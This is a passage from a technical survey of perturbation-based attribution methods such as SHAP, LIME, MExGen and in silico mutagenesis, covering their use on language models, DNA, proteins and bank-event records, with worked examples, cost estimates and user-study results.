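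Chen and Guo also had ChatGPT-5.2 rate the risks that companies describe in their annual reports, from 0 to 10. It gave Silicon Valley Bank's report for 2022 a 10.0. The section on credit risks received 4.04 of those points, the section on market and liquidity risks received 2.75, and the other four sections shared the remaining 3.21. The bank collapsed in March 2023 after rising interest rates reduced the value of its investments and customers withdrew their deposits.

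The scores fit what happened, but this is weak evidence that they describe the model correctly. ChatGPT-5.2 may have recognised the bank and known about its collapse. Wells Fargo's 2024 report also received an average rating of 10.0, the top of the scale, so deleting the credit section might leave the rating at 10 even though that section has a score of 4.04. The exact calculation for six sections covers all 64 combinations, including the six that lack just one section, so it already contains the effect of deleting each section.

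Recent work on ordinary text also gives perturbation methods some support. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) describes perturbation and gradient methods as more reliable than attention weights. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* uses LIME and Kernel SHAP partly because such methods tend to do well on faithfulness tests, as SHAP did in Leemann and colleagues' comparison.

In Huang and Chan's corrected comparison, Value Zeroing came first most often, leading or tying in 7 of 20 combinations of model, dataset and measure. This method sets a token's internal representation to zero and measures the effect, so it needs access to the model's internals. Their test also sets tokens to zero, though at the input, which may have favored Value Zeroing. The comparison did not include LIME or SHAP.

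## What changes when the model writes text instead of choosing a label?

SHAP and LIME explain a single number, which for a classifier is the probability of a label. A model that writes text predicts a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. A six-token answer comes from six such predictions, so there is no single number to explain.

*Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, a blog post about using Shapley values with language models, treats each token prediction as a separate classification. Its example prompt, "Is this the Krusty Krab?", has eight tokens. The most likely first token of the answer is "No", with a log-probability of about −1.02, or 36%. The program computes Shapley values for "No", appends "No" to the prompt, and repeats the process for each later token, perturbing only the original eight. For a six-token answer, this gives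 a table of 8 × 6 = 48 scores.

Each score in the table depends on the part of the answer already written. Suppose a passage in the prompt is the model's source for the answer "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen". Deleting the passage makes "Wilhelm" much less likely, but once the answer contains "Wilhelm Conrad", the model can probably complete the name from what it learned in training. The passage then scores high for the first name and low for the surname.

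If Shapley values are computed for the log-probability of each output token, an input token's values add up to its value for the whole answer. This is because Shapley values are linear and the answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities.

### One number for a whole answer

The other approach is to measure how far a change to the prompt moves the model from its original answer. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, call a function that does this a scalarizer. One of the six they compare uses the model's probabilities:

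S = (1/ℓ) Σ log p(yₜ | altered prompt, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here y₁ to y_ℓ are the tokens of the original answer. The formula only measures how likely that answer still is, so the model doesn't write anything new.

The other five scalarizers need only text. The model answers the altered prompt, and the scalarizer compares the new answer with the original. One compares embeddings of the whole answers, and another, BERTScore, compares embeddings token by token. Two more use a second model to estimate the probability of generating the original answer given the new one. The last estimates the log-odds that the new answer follows logically from the original.

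The choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose a prompt contains an email about a meeting and an instruction to reply in a full sentence, and the model writes "The meeting is on Tuesday." The numbers below are invented.

| Deleted part | New answer | Drop in average log-probability | Drop in embedding similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The date | "The meeting is on Wednesday." | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| The instruction | "Tuesday." | 0.25 | 0.30 |

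Removing the date lowers the probability of "Tuesday" from 0.9 to 0.01, which reduces its log-probability by 4.5, or 0.75 when averaged over six tokens. Removing the instruction makes only the first token, "The", less likely. The date therefore matters more when the output is scored by probability, but the instruction matters more when it is scored by similarity, because two sentences that differ only in the day have similar embeddings.

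The average also depends on the answer's length. If the same mistake about the day were in a 60-token answer, the drop would be 0.075 instead of 0.75.

The differences are also large in practice. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared scores based on log-probability with scores based on text alone, and found rank correlations of 0.43 to 0.58 for summaries of news articles and 0.44 to 0.47 for questions about Wikipedia passages. The text-only scalarizers agreed much better with each other, at 0.68 to 0.95. Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend log-probability where it is available, because its rankings also did well when tested with other scalarizers.

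### MExGen

Monteiro Paes and colleagues' method, MExGen, combines a scalarizer with a coarse-to-fine search:

1. Divide the text into sentences and score each one.
2. Select a few sentences with the highest scores, provided they pass a threshold.
3. Split those into phrases or words, leave the other sentences whole, and score all the pieces again.

The scores can come from leave-one-out or from two modified methods, C-LIME and L-SHAP. C-LIME modifies LIME to delete only a few pieces at a time, so its samples stay much closer to the original text, and it uses five or ten runs per piece. L-SHAP averages a piece's effect over deletions of its neighbours and always keeps the more distant text.

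The search can miss repeated information. If two distant sentences both give the date, they may score too low in step 1 for the program to examine their words.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested the rankings by deleting the highest-scoring pieces, up to 20% of the tokens, and measuring how far the output moved from the original answer. The table shows the area under the resulting curve for five of their eight combinations of model and dataset. Higher values are better, but they can be compared only within a row because the output measure varies between rows.

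| Task and model | C-LIME | L-SHAP | Leave-one-out | SHAP, partition explainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM summaries, DistilBART | 13.6 | 13.8 | 13.1 | 9.4 |
| XSUM summaries, Llama-3 8B | 22.4 | 22.2 | 22.1 | 20.2 |
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries, Flan-UL2 | 32.1 | 32.0 | 32.1 | 33.2 |
| SQuAD questions, Flan-T5-Large | 62.7 | 61.1 | 60.2 | 58.8 |
| SQuAD questions, Llama-3 8B | 56.4 | 57.0 | 54.9 | 38.5 |

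All three versions of MExGen beat SHAP in seven of the eight combinations. Leave-one-out came close to the more elaborate methods, so much of the advantage over SHAP probably comes from how MExGen divides the text. The test may also favour MExGen because it computes its scores by deleting text, whereas SHAP's text module normally replaces it.

Asking the model to rank the parts of its own input worked less well. On XSUM, DeepSeek-V3's own rankings scored 10.5, compared with 12.3 to 12.7 for MExGen. On CNN/Daily Mail they scored 13.5, level with the leave-one-out version of MExGen and slightly below the other two versions.

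In a user study, 88 machine-learning practitioners compared explanations of DistilBART's summaries. More of them thought explanations based on BERTScore explained the model better than those based on log-probability (57% against 35%), and more preferred them (64% against 31%). They also favoured C-LIME over L-SHAP, although the two had performed almost equally in the automated tests. Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest that text-only access may sometimes involve no loss. The study supports this only weakly, because it measured only how faithful the explanations seemed to people.

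### The same prompt, different answers

Language models usually choose each token at random according to its probability, so the same prompt can produce different answers. If a model answers "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30% of the time, two runs of the same prompt will give different answers 42% of the time. If we deleted a word that has no effect and compared one answer from before the deletion with one from after, the answers would often differ anyway, and the word would appear to matter.

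Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, compare sets of answers instead. Their method, distribution-based sensitivity analysis, works as follows:

1. Generate 40 answers to the original prompt.
2. Replace a word with a near-synonym and generate 40 more. In one prompt, the substitutes for "defendant" are "accused", "respondent" and "litigant".
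3. Convert the answers to embeddings and compute the energy distance. This is twice the average distance between answers to different prompts, minus the average distance within each set of answers.
4. Mix the 80 answers and split them into two random groups 500 times. The p-value is the share of splits with an energy distance at least as large as the real one.
5. Average the distances and p-values over the synonyms and over all occurrences of the word.

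Suppose "yes" and "no" are a distance of 1 apart, and swapping in a synonym lowers the share of "yes" answers from 70% to 40%. The average distance between answers from before and after the swap is 0.54, and the average distances within each set are 0.42 and 0.48. The energy distance is therefore 2 × 0.54 − 0.42 − 0.48 = 0.18. For two identical prompts, the energy distance would be zero with unlimited answers, but it averages about 0.02 with 40 answers each. Step 4 is necessary because this sampling error gives even irrelevant words positive scores.

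Replacing words with synonyms also changes what the score measures. Replacing "defendant" with "accused" keeps the information, so a high score indicates that the model is sensitive to wording, and a low score doesn't mean that it ignores the defendant. The scores also depend on how close the synonyms are. Rauba and colleagues define sensitivity as the change in output divided by the size of the change in input, but their algorithm leaves out the division. In a prompt about insider trading, one substitution replaces "insider" with "in-house", which is a bigger change than replacing "senior" with "high-ranking".

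In a medical example, none of the five highest-scoring words had a significant effect, and Rauba and colleagues conclude that the model is stable. This conclusion is doubtful because they average each word's p-values across its synonyms. If two synonyms have p-values of 0.001 and the third has 0.5, the average is 0.167, so the word counts as insignificant even though two of its three synonyms clearly changed the answers.

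Rauba and colleagues also compared the word rankings of seven models. The correlations between pairs of models ranged from −0.07 to 0.44, and the correlation between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 was 0.14. They attribute these low correlations to differences between the models. Noise could also explain part of the disagreement, since words with no detectable effect end up in a nearly random order. Running the analysis twice on the same model and comparing the rankings would show how much disagreement comes from noise.

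### Shapley values with random answers

Random answers cause a further problem for Shapley values, which use the output for each coalition several times. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, analyse which Shapley properties survive under four ways of running the model:

| Procedure | Completeness | Equal scores for interchangeable tokens | Zero for tokens that change nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
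| New answer at every use | No | Yes | Yes |
| One stored answer per coalition | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sliding window | No | No | Yes |
| Leave-one-out | No | Yes | Yes |

An example with two tokens, A and B, shows why new answers break completeness. Suppose the output is 0 with neither token, 0.5 with only B, and 1 with both. With only A, the output is 0.8 when the program computes A's score and 0.6 when it computes B's.

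- A's score is ½ × (0.8 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 0.5) = 0.65.
- B's score is ½ × (0.5 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 0.6) = 0.45.

The scores add up to 1.10 instead of 1. Storing and reusing the first answer gives scores of 0.65 and 0.35, which add up to 1. But if the stored answer had been the one worth 0.6, the scores would have been 0.55 and 0.45. Naudot and colleagues warn that storing answers can make the model seem less random than it is.

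Averaging several answers per coalition reduces the noise. Naudot and colleagues point out that this still doesn't guarantee completeness, although the remaining gap averages zero and shrinks with more answers.

The zero score in the last column of the table applies only if the recorded outputs with and without the token are exactly equal. Even if a token has no effect on the probabilities of the answers, the outputs will usually differ by chance, so the token will get a small positive or negative score. Storing answers doesn't prevent this, because the coalitions with and without the token have separate stored answers.

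The sliding window computes Shapley values within a few neighbouring tokens while keeping the rest of the text, then averages each token's scores over the windows that contain it. Suppose either of two interchangeable statements, A and B, is enough for an output of 1, and an irrelevant statement follows them. With windows of two statements, A and B each get 0.5 in the first window. In the second window, A is always present, so B gets 0. A therefore ends up with 0.5 and B with 0.25, even though they are interchangeable, and the scores add up to only 0.75. L-SHAP also keeps the text outside a neighbourhood, so it too can miss distant duplicates.

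Naudot and colleagues tested the procedures on GPT-4.1 mini, which had to name a disease from a list of symptoms. With ten symptoms, generating a new answer every time one is needed takes 10,240 runs, while storing and reusing answers takes 1,024. A sliding window of three takes at most 64 runs, and leave-one-out takes 11. As the number of symptoms varied, the scores from stored answers stayed closest to those from new answers, while the leave-one-out scores fluctuated in how well they agreed with them.

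### What closed models reveal

Token probabilities would remove much of this randomness, because a single run can give the probability of the original answer. But several closed models no longer provide these probabilities.

*Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced log-probabilities for Google's Gemini models in July 2025. J_Kvt later asked on Google's developer forum why they had disappeared, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*. According to the reply, Gemini 3 models intentionally no longer return them. They still worked for the older Gemini 2.5 Flash.

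OpenAI's guide *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for log-probabilities unless they turn reasoning off. Reasoning can be turned off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* lists Claude among the models that provide no log-probabilities.

OpenAI's Chat Completions API gives only partial access to log probabilities, with a maximum of 20 alternatives per position, according to *Missing logprobs in Chat Completions response*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. Monteiro Paes and colleagues explain that such a short list may not be enough, because after a large deletion the tokens of the original answer can become so unlikely that they drop off the list.

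Without probabilities, a program has access only to the answer the model gives. If the model always picks the most likely token, a word whose deletion doesn't change that choice scores zero.

Repeated sampling can estimate the probability, but a precise estimate takes many samples. With 40 answers, the estimate of a probability of 0.55 has a standard error of about 0.08, and reducing that to 0.01 takes about 2,500 answers. In reasoning models, the final answer also depends on hidden reasoning that differs between runs.

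### Runs for a long prompt

The number of runs grows quickly with the length of the prompt. The table covers a prompt of 10,000 tokens in 400 sentences with a 200-token answer. Its costs use the prices in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* ($10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens). One run costs about $0.11 if we charge every altered prompt at full length and ignore reasoning tokens.

| Method | Runs | Cost |
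|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, sentences | 401 | $44 |
| C-LIME, sentences, ten runs each | 4,000 | $440 |
| The same, then splitting three sentences into tokens | 8,720 | $959 |
| Leave-one-out, tokens | 10,001 | $1,100 |
| Shapley values, tokens, 100 random orders | about 1,000,000 | $110,000 |
| Sensitivity analysis, three substitutes per token, 40 answers each | 1,200,040 | $132,000 |

OpenAI's batch processing would halve these costs. The first four rows are based on one answer per altered prompt, so they don't account for randomness in the answers. Repeating each run 40 times would raise the cost of leave-one-out on tokens to about $44,000.

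*TextGenSHAP* (Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues, 2024) reduces computation by searching passages first, then sentences, then words, and skipping any part whose score is below a threshold. TracLLM uses a similar search to find the passages that contributed to an answer.

TextGenSHAP scores answers by their probabilities instead of their log-probabilities. Generating an answer reveals only one of the possible outputs, so the others are recorded as having a probability of zero, whose logarithm is minus infinity. TextGenSHAP treats each input token as a voter that can help elect an answer. For a question about the first Nobel Prize in Physics, the candidates include Röntgen, Marie Curie and Ernest Lawrence. A token gets credit for "Röntgen" whenever adding that token to the input makes that answer more likely.

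Decreases don't count, so the scores lose completeness, meaning they no longer add up to the overall change. If the answer switches from Curie to Röntgen, back to Curie and then to Röntgen again as tokens are added, the tokens get credit for two switches to Röntgen, although the overall change is only one switch.

TextGenSHAP also saves earlier answers as guesses. For each altered prompt, it checks whether the model would give one of them again, which is faster than generating the answer token by token. With ten documents and 100 random orders, plain Shapley values took 20.3 hours for T5-XXL. The search cut this to 1.96 hours, and adding the guesses cut it to 1.10 hours. For the smaller T5-large, the time fell from 12.3 hours to 10 minutes. Guessing requires control over how the model runs, so users of a closed model can adopt only the search.

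### "Answer in 1 word"

Leap, a company that works on AI interpretability, gives an example of such a search with its open-source library PIZZA. In the prompt, Mary puts an apple in a box labelled "pencils", and John enters the room. The prompt asks what John thinks is in the box and ends with "Answer in 1 word." GPT-3.5 got it wrong. These are some of PIZZA's scores:

| Part of the prompt | Scores | Sum |
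|---|---|---|
| "apple" | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| "Answer in 1 word" | 0.14, 0.26, 0.27, 0.31 | 0.98 |
| Nine tokens from "box is labelled" to "John" | 0.09 each | 0.81 |
| Nine tokens from "enters the room" to "think is" | 0.03 each | 0.27 |

Leap noticed that the instruction scored higher than the contents of the box, changed the instruction, and got a better answer. The scores helped identify a part of the prompt that someone looking for a reasoning error might have overlooked. But the instruction scores higher only when the scores of its four words are added together, because "apple" has the highest single score. When answers are random, a convincing test would also run both versions of the prompt many times.

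The blocks of identical scores probably come from PIZZA's hierarchical perturbation, which first removes large overlapping chunks of the prompt. It splits a chunk into smaller ones only if the chunk's score is above a threshold, by default the middle of the range of scores. Tokens in chunks that aren't split keep the scores of those chunks. The method saves many runs when only a few tokens matter, but Leap estimates that the worst case can take four times as many runs as testing each token.

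The first block contains both the label "pencils" and the name "John" from the next sentence. The program apparently never tested the two words separately, so their equal scores don't show that they had equal effects. The label is the clue to what John would believe. Its low score could mean that it had little effect on GPT-3.5's answer, or that removing the whole block had several effects that partly cancelled out. Removing only the label and collecting a set of answers would help distinguish these explanations.

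## Do the same limits hold for DNA, proteins and event records?

DNA has only four letters (A, C, G and T), so a perturbation method can try all three possible substitutions at each position instead of choosing a removal rule, which is a difficulty with text. Every altered sequence is also a molecule that could exist. *Multi-scale dissection, compaction and derivatization of mammalian developmental enhancers* describes a physical library with nearly every single-letter change to 300-letter stretches of regulatory DNA.

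Neural networks take DNA sequences as input and predict, for example, how strongly a protein will bind to them. Proteins that regulate genes bind at motifs, which are short patterns of letters, so researchers hope that attribution scores will pick out the motifs.

### Trying every letter

The standard perturbation method in genomics is in silico mutagenesis, or mutation on a computer. Koo, Majdandzic and colleagues (2021), in *Global importance analysis*, describe it as follows:

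1. Run the network on the original sequence.
2. Change one letter to each of the other three, run the network each time, and subtract the original output.
3. Repeat this at every position. The results form a map with four rows, one per letter, and a column for each position.
4. For a single score per position, square the differences in its column, add them up and take the square root. This score has no sign.

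Testing every single-letter substitution in a DNA sequence of L letters takes 3L + 1 model runs, or 901 for 300 letters. Testing every single-token substitution in a 300-token text with a vocabulary of 50,000 would take about 15 million.

The map gives the network's exact response to each single change. It doesn't cover combinations, and 300 letters already allow 403,650 double substitutions.

### Two copies of a binding site

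*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) shows how changing one input at a time can miss inputs that matter. Its example is a small network that adds two inputs and caps the sum at 1. When both inputs are 1, setting either to 0 leaves the output unchanged, just as removing one of two passages that give the same date can leave a model's answer unchanged.

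Binding sites can be redundant in the same way. Suppose a sequence contains two copies of TGAGTCA, the site for the human protein AP-1. A hypothetical network outputs 1 if at least one copy is intact and 0 otherwise, and any change to a copy disables it. In silico mutagenesis tests 42 single substitutions in the two sites, and each scores 0. If the sequence had only one copy, all 21 substitutions in it would score −1. Adding up one score per position would then give −7, although the output can fall by only 1.

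Seitz, McCandlish and colleagues found a milder form of both effects in a network that predicts how accessible DNA is to proteins (*Interpreting cis-regulatory mechanisms from genomic deep neural networks using surrogate models*, 2024). They studied 50 human sequences with two AP-1 sites each. Damaging both sites lowered the output by more than the sum of the separate effects. Two important mutations in the same site lowered it by less than the sum of their separate effects, because one was enough to stop AP-1 from binding.

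DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar and colleagues propose, compares the input with a reference and passes the differences back through the network. It gives each input in the tiny network 0.5 instead of 0. It needs access to the network's internals, though, and its scores still depend on how many copies of a motif the input contains. In Shrikumar and colleagues' tests on simulated DNA with up to three copies, DeepLIFT divided the credit among the copies.

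Repeated copies of a motif are not always redundant. Koo and colleagues trained a network to predict how strongly RNA binds to a protein called RBFOX1. Each added copy of the motif UGCAUG raised the predicted binding by about the same amount, unless the copies were too close together. In silico mutagenesis should work much better on such a network than on one where copies are redundant, but you can't tell from the sequence alone which kind of network you have.

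To find this out, Koo and colleagues used global importance analysis. They generated 1,000 synthetic sequences of 41 letters, inserted a motif at the same place in each, and averaged the change in output:

importance = (1/1,000) Σ ( f(sequence with motif) − f(sequence) )

Varying the surrounding letters averages out the effect of any one context. Scoring whole motifs also avoids counting the same loss once per letter.

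However, this result describes the network's average behaviour, which can hide opposite effects. For another protein, VTS1, the motif occurred in a loop of folded RNA in sequences with high binding scores and in a paired stem in sequences with low ones. Koo and colleagues had to test the two positions separately to show that the network had learned the difference.

Laboratory biologists face the same difficulty. *Conserved regions upstream of BRC1B regulate bud dormancy in tomato* reports that mutating one regulatory region at a time only partly inhibited bud growth, and suggests that the regions may partly compensate for one another.

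### SQUID

Single-letter maps are also noisy. A network's output can jump between nearly identical sequences for no biological reason, and in silico mutagenesis records every jump. Seitz and colleagues developed SQUID to smooth them out:

1. Make 100,000 copies of the sequence, giving each letter a 10% chance of changing.
2. Run the network on every copy.
3. Fit a surrogate model that adds up a weight for each letter and converts the total into an output with a flexible curve. A separate part of the surrogate models the noise.
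4. Use the weights as scores.

The design imitates laboratory experiments that, as Tareen, Kooshkbaghi and colleagues (2022) explain in *MAVE-NN*, measure thousands to millions of variants in parallel.

SQUID resembles LIME, but the curve lets it represent effects that level off. In the accessibility network, almost any two mutations in an AP-1 site brought the output close to its background level, so a third could lower it only slightly more. A linear surrogate would still subtract a fixed amount for the third mutation. For one sequence, the squared correlation between the surrogate's predictions and the network's was 0.862 with SQUID and 0.584 with a linear version of LIME.

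The 100,000 copies also include some with both AP-1 sites disabled, which single substitutions never produce. If a change to any of six key letters disables a site, about 22% of the copies lose both.

SQUID can describe how sites interact by adding a term for every pair of letters, though Seitz and colleagues had trouble fitting this version to sequences longer than about 100 letters. At one location with three AP-1 sites, fitting with the curve gave positive interactions for some combinations of sites and negative interactions for others. Without the curve, the interactions were positive for every pair, because the pair terms had absorbed the levelling-off.

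Seitz and colleagues also compared maps of the same motif at 50 places in the genome, and SQUID's maps varied less than those from in silico mutagenesis or LIME. This is only moderate evidence in SQUID's favour, because any method that smooths heavily will produce similar maps, and a motif may really work differently in different places. Koo and colleagues suggest that seemingly noisy scores beside the VTS1 motif may reflect how the RNA folds.

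### A comparison with laboratory measurements

For DNA, unlike text, researchers can check attribution scores against experiments by making the same substitutions in real DNA and measuring the effects. Seitz and colleagues used such measurements for 15 disease-associated stretches of the human genome. The table shows the average correlation between each method's scores and the measured effects of single-letter changes, for three networks.

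| Method | Enformer | Basenji-32 | ResidualBind-32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.298 | 0.273 | 0.285 |
| In silico mutagenesis | 0.450 | 0.358 | 0.339 |
| Linear surrogate, as in LIME | 0.449 | 0.370 | 0.357 |
| SQUID | 0.480 | 0.404 | 0.391 |

The linear surrogate did no better than in silico mutagenesis on Enformer and slightly better on the other two networks. SQUID's curve and noise model added about 0.03 in each case, so they account for most of the gain.

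In silico mutagenesis gives exactly what the network predicts for each variant. If SQUID's scores are closer to the laboratory results, they must differ from those predictions, so SQUID has corrected some of the network's errors. This helps people find harmful mutations, but it hides errors that someone auditing the network needs to see.

SQUID also needs about 110 times as many model runs as in silico mutagenesis for a 300-letter sequence, or 100,000 in total. Seitz and colleagues recommend it for studying particular sequences in depth rather than for scanning whole genomes.

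### Proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are 20 common kinds, so each position has 19 possible substitutions. Testing all the single substitutions in a chain of 300 amino acids takes 5,700 runs, but testing all the double substitutions would take about 16 million.

The double changes matter because the chain folds, bringing distant positions into contact. Suppose a positively charged amino acid touches a negatively charged one, and their attraction stabilises the protein. Reversing either charge alone makes the two repel each other and lowers stability by, say, 2 units. Reversing both restores the attraction and the original stability. The two separate effects add up to −4, but the combined effect is 0, so the interaction is +4. Geneticists call this kind of interaction epistasis.

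Protein language models learn from large collections of amino acid chains much as text models learn from sentences. In *Residue-Level Attributions in Protein Language Models Do Not Recover Allergen Epitopes*, Yao, Song and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on top of a small protein language model, ESM-2, to recognise proteins that cause allergies. The classifier ranked a random allergen above a random harmless protein 97% of the time.

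Epitopes are the parts of a protein that the immune system recognises. On 61 allergens with known epitopes, neither masking one amino acid at a time nor Integrated Gradients produced attribution scores that picked out the epitopes significantly better than random scores did.

Either the scores didn't reflect what the classifier used, or the classifier didn't rely on epitopes. To find out which, Yao and colleagues masked the 40% of positions that Integrated Gradients ranked highest. The predicted allergy risk fell significantly more than when they masked random positions, so the scores did reflect what the classifier used.

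Yao and colleagues also tried all 19 substitutions at each position. Substitutions had larger effects outside the known epitopes than inside them, and larger effects when they changed the electric charge than when they preserved it. Yao and colleagues suspect that the classifier relies on general chemical properties and composition. The database of epitopes is incomplete, so some positions outside the known epitopes may be unrecorded epitopes. Still, a food company that altered the highest-scoring positions might lower the classifier's output without making the protein safer.

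Evidence is sometimes more concentrated. *Structural Interpretations of Protein Language Model Representations via Differentiable Graph Partitioning (2026)* reports that the top-ranked amino acids were enough to recover the original prediction in a task that sorts enzymes by function.

### Bank transactions and other events

Event records are sequences too, but each event has several parts, such as a type, a time and an amount. The sequences can be long, averaging 213, 313 and 888 events in the three bank-transaction datasets used in *How to model Human Actions distribution with Event Sequence Data (2025)*.

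*TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) adapts Kernel SHAP to event records and tests it on a recurrent network that detects bank-account takeovers. The method removes an event by replacing its features with their averages in the training data. It can score whole events, features across all events, or a single feature of a single event.

Old events usually have little effect on this network, and scoring them all separately makes the estimates unstable. TimeSHAP therefore groups them before it scores the rest:

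1. Put every event except the latest into an "old" group.
2. Calculate the Shapley values of the old group and the recent events, treated as two players. This takes four runs.
3. If the old group's value is close enough to zero, keep it as one unit. Otherwise, move its latest event to the recent group and repeat step 2.

The table shows the effect on 1,000 sequences that the network flagged as fraud. The tolerance is how far from zero the old group's value may be.

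| | No grouping | Tolerance 0.025 | Tolerance 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median number of units to score | 138.5 | 14 | 9 |
| Sequences short enough for exact Shapley values | 10% | 58.3% | 78.8% |
| Standard deviation over ten runs, relative to the mean | 1.71 | 0.98 | 0.68 |

With a tolerance of 0.025, the scores still varied between runs by about as much as their average size. Grouping old events can also hide important ones whose effects cancel out.

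On average, the latest event accounted for 41% of the network's score, but in one case it contributed only 0.001 to a score of 0.84. The largest contribution in that case, 0.48, came from a change to the account settings four events earlier. A login and several transactions followed that change, a familiar pattern in stolen accounts.

Bento and colleagues explain the latest transaction's Shapley value of 0.001 by saying that earlier events had already shown the account to be suspicious. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Shapley values also average over orders in which the latest transaction comes first. Probably either the transaction wasn't suspicious by itself, or it raised the model's output in some contexts and lowered it in others.

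Other methods group events throughout the sequence. *WindowSHAP* (Nayebi, Tipirneni and colleagues, 2022) merges neighbouring time points into windows of fixed or varying length. For 120-hour records, merging ten points at a time cut computing time by 80% compared with Kernel SHAP.

The saving comes from having fewer units to score. When *GroupSegment-SHAP (2026)* gave every method 50 model queries, Kernel SHAP took 0.026 seconds per sample, while WindowSHAP took 0.534 and TimeSHAP took 2.001.

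Fixed windows can also split a meaningful group of events. Sahatova, Oyamada and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution-Based Explainability Analysis of Deep Learning Models in Predictive Process Monitoring*, argue that explaining a business process, such as a loan application, one event at a time is too fragmented. They divide each record at unusual steps, then calculate a SHAP score for each segment.

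Their formula gives each step from one activity to the next a score of −log(p), where p is how often the second activity follows the first. Cutting there replaces the score with a fixed penalty, so the division with the lowest total score cuts at every step that scores above the penalty. With a penalty of 2, that means every step with a probability below about 0.14. This keeps routine steps together, but an unusual activity may matter because of the one just before it, and a cut between them puts the two in separate segments.

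### Which limits come from language?

It is hard to choose a replacement for a word because the replacement has to fit the sentence's grammar and meaning. A DNA base has only three possible substitutes, and any of them gives a well-formed sequence.

A DNA base, like a token of text, can't be changed slightly, because there is nothing halfway between A and G. Event records allow small changes only in some fields. A program can raise a payment by one cent, but it can't slightly change an event's type from login to transaction.

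Unfamiliar inputs also occur outside language when a method uses an artificial baseline. One of the baselines that Shrikumar and colleagues use for DNA gives every position 30% A, 20% C, 20% G and 30% T, but a real DNA strand has only one base at each position. Sahatova and colleagues build a baseline event from the average of each numeric field and the most common value of each categorical field. In bank data, where most events are logins, this could produce a login with a payment amount.

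Redundancy, joint effects and cancellation occur wherever a model combines many symbols, even without grammar or meaning. Examples include two AP-1 sites in DNA or two touching amino acids in a protein. Estimates become unstable because of the number of units, so a long bank record has this problem as much as a long review does. Better substitutes for missing words would therefore not solve these problems.

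## Are tokens the right unit for a human reader?

A tokenizer can split "ailments" into "ai", "lm" and "ents", and a score for "lm" is no use to a reader. Software can merge the pieces back into words, but Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) argue in *More Than Words* that single words are still too small. A word's score leaves out the context that models such as BERT take into account. In a long text, a display of the scores marks many scattered words, including repeats and synonyms, which the reader has to piece together.

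Zafar and colleagues score whole sentences instead. A sentence's score can be the sum of its tokens' SHAP scores, or it can be computed by treating the sentence as one player and removing it whole. A ten-sentence film review has only 1,024 coalitions of sentences, compared with about 10⁷⁰ for its 232 words.

### Do highlights help people label a text?

Zafar and colleagues tested word and sentence highlights on paid online workers, who judged whether a film review was positive or negative, or whether a Wikipedia article sounded promotional or neutral. Some workers saw plain text, some saw the words that scored highest for a BERT classifier highlighted, and some saw the highest-scoring sentences highlighted. Both kinds of highlight covered 10% of the text, so the program cut off sentences that were too long. Each worker labelled 50 texts.

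| Texts | Highlights | Correct labels | Average time for 50 texts | Labels collected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | None | 87% | 2,111 s | 750 |
| Film reviews | Words | 80% | 2,084 s | 650 |
| Film reviews | Sentences | 84% | 2,104 s | 750 |
| Wikipedia | None | 62% | 2,292 s | 600 |
| Wikipedia | Words | 61% | 3,134 s | 600 |
| Wikipedia | Sentences | 65% | 2,047 s | 750 |

Accuracy was higher with sentence highlights than with word highlights on both tasks, but the evidence for a real difference is weak. The p-value for the difference was 0.03 on film reviews, above the threshold of 0.017 set by the correction for multiple comparisons. On Wikipedia it was 0.10, although Zafar and colleagues describe that improvement as significant.

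At 50 labels per worker, each group also had only 12 to 15 people. The statistical tests treat every label as independent, but one careless worker would contribute 50 of them.

The times differ more on Wikipedia, where workers took about 63 seconds per text with word highlights and 41 seconds with sentence highlights. Times varied a lot between workers, though, with standard deviations of 1,645 and 1,146 seconds for all 50 texts.

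On film reviews, workers did best with no highlights. Zafar and colleagues suspect that highlights help only when a task is hard. Workers already labelled 87% of the reviews correctly without highlights, which may have drawn attention away from other useful parts of the text.

The study measured whether people found the correct label, not whether they understood the classifier. The correct label matched the classifier's prediction on at least 92% of the texts, but a worker can use a highlighted sentence to label a review correctly without knowing how the classifier would respond if someone changed the sentence.

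### Do sentence scores change less?

Zafar and colleagues also trained pairs of models that differed only in their random starting weights. The two models in a pair agreed on the label for at least 96% of the film reviews and Wikipedia articles, and for 80–91% of a set of medical abstracts. If the explanations reflect what the models learned, the top-ranked quarter of words or sentences should be similar for both.

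For BERT on film reviews, the top sentences were identical in 53% of cases, while the top words were never identical. Across four models, sentences also overlapped more than words on film reviews and medical abstracts. But on Wikipedia articles, words overlapped more for all four models, by 4 to 25 percentage points.

The number of sentences probably explains some of this. The average film review has ten sentences, the average medical abstract eight, and the average Wikipedia article 117. Two models' rankings are much more likely to match on the top two or three sentences than on the top 58 words. But chance doesn't explain the whole result on film reviews, because two random rankings of ten sentences would have the same top two only about 2% of the time.

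Chance matters more in another of their tests, which compares explanations of a trained model with those of a copy whose final layers have random weights. The explanations should differ. The top sentences had no overlap in 49% of film reviews, compared with 8% for the top words. But two random rankings of ten sentences would have no overlap in the top two 62% of the time, while two random rankings of 232 words would almost always share some of the top 58, so the result is weak evidence about which unit is better. With Integrated Gradients instead of SHAP, words did better on this test in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset.

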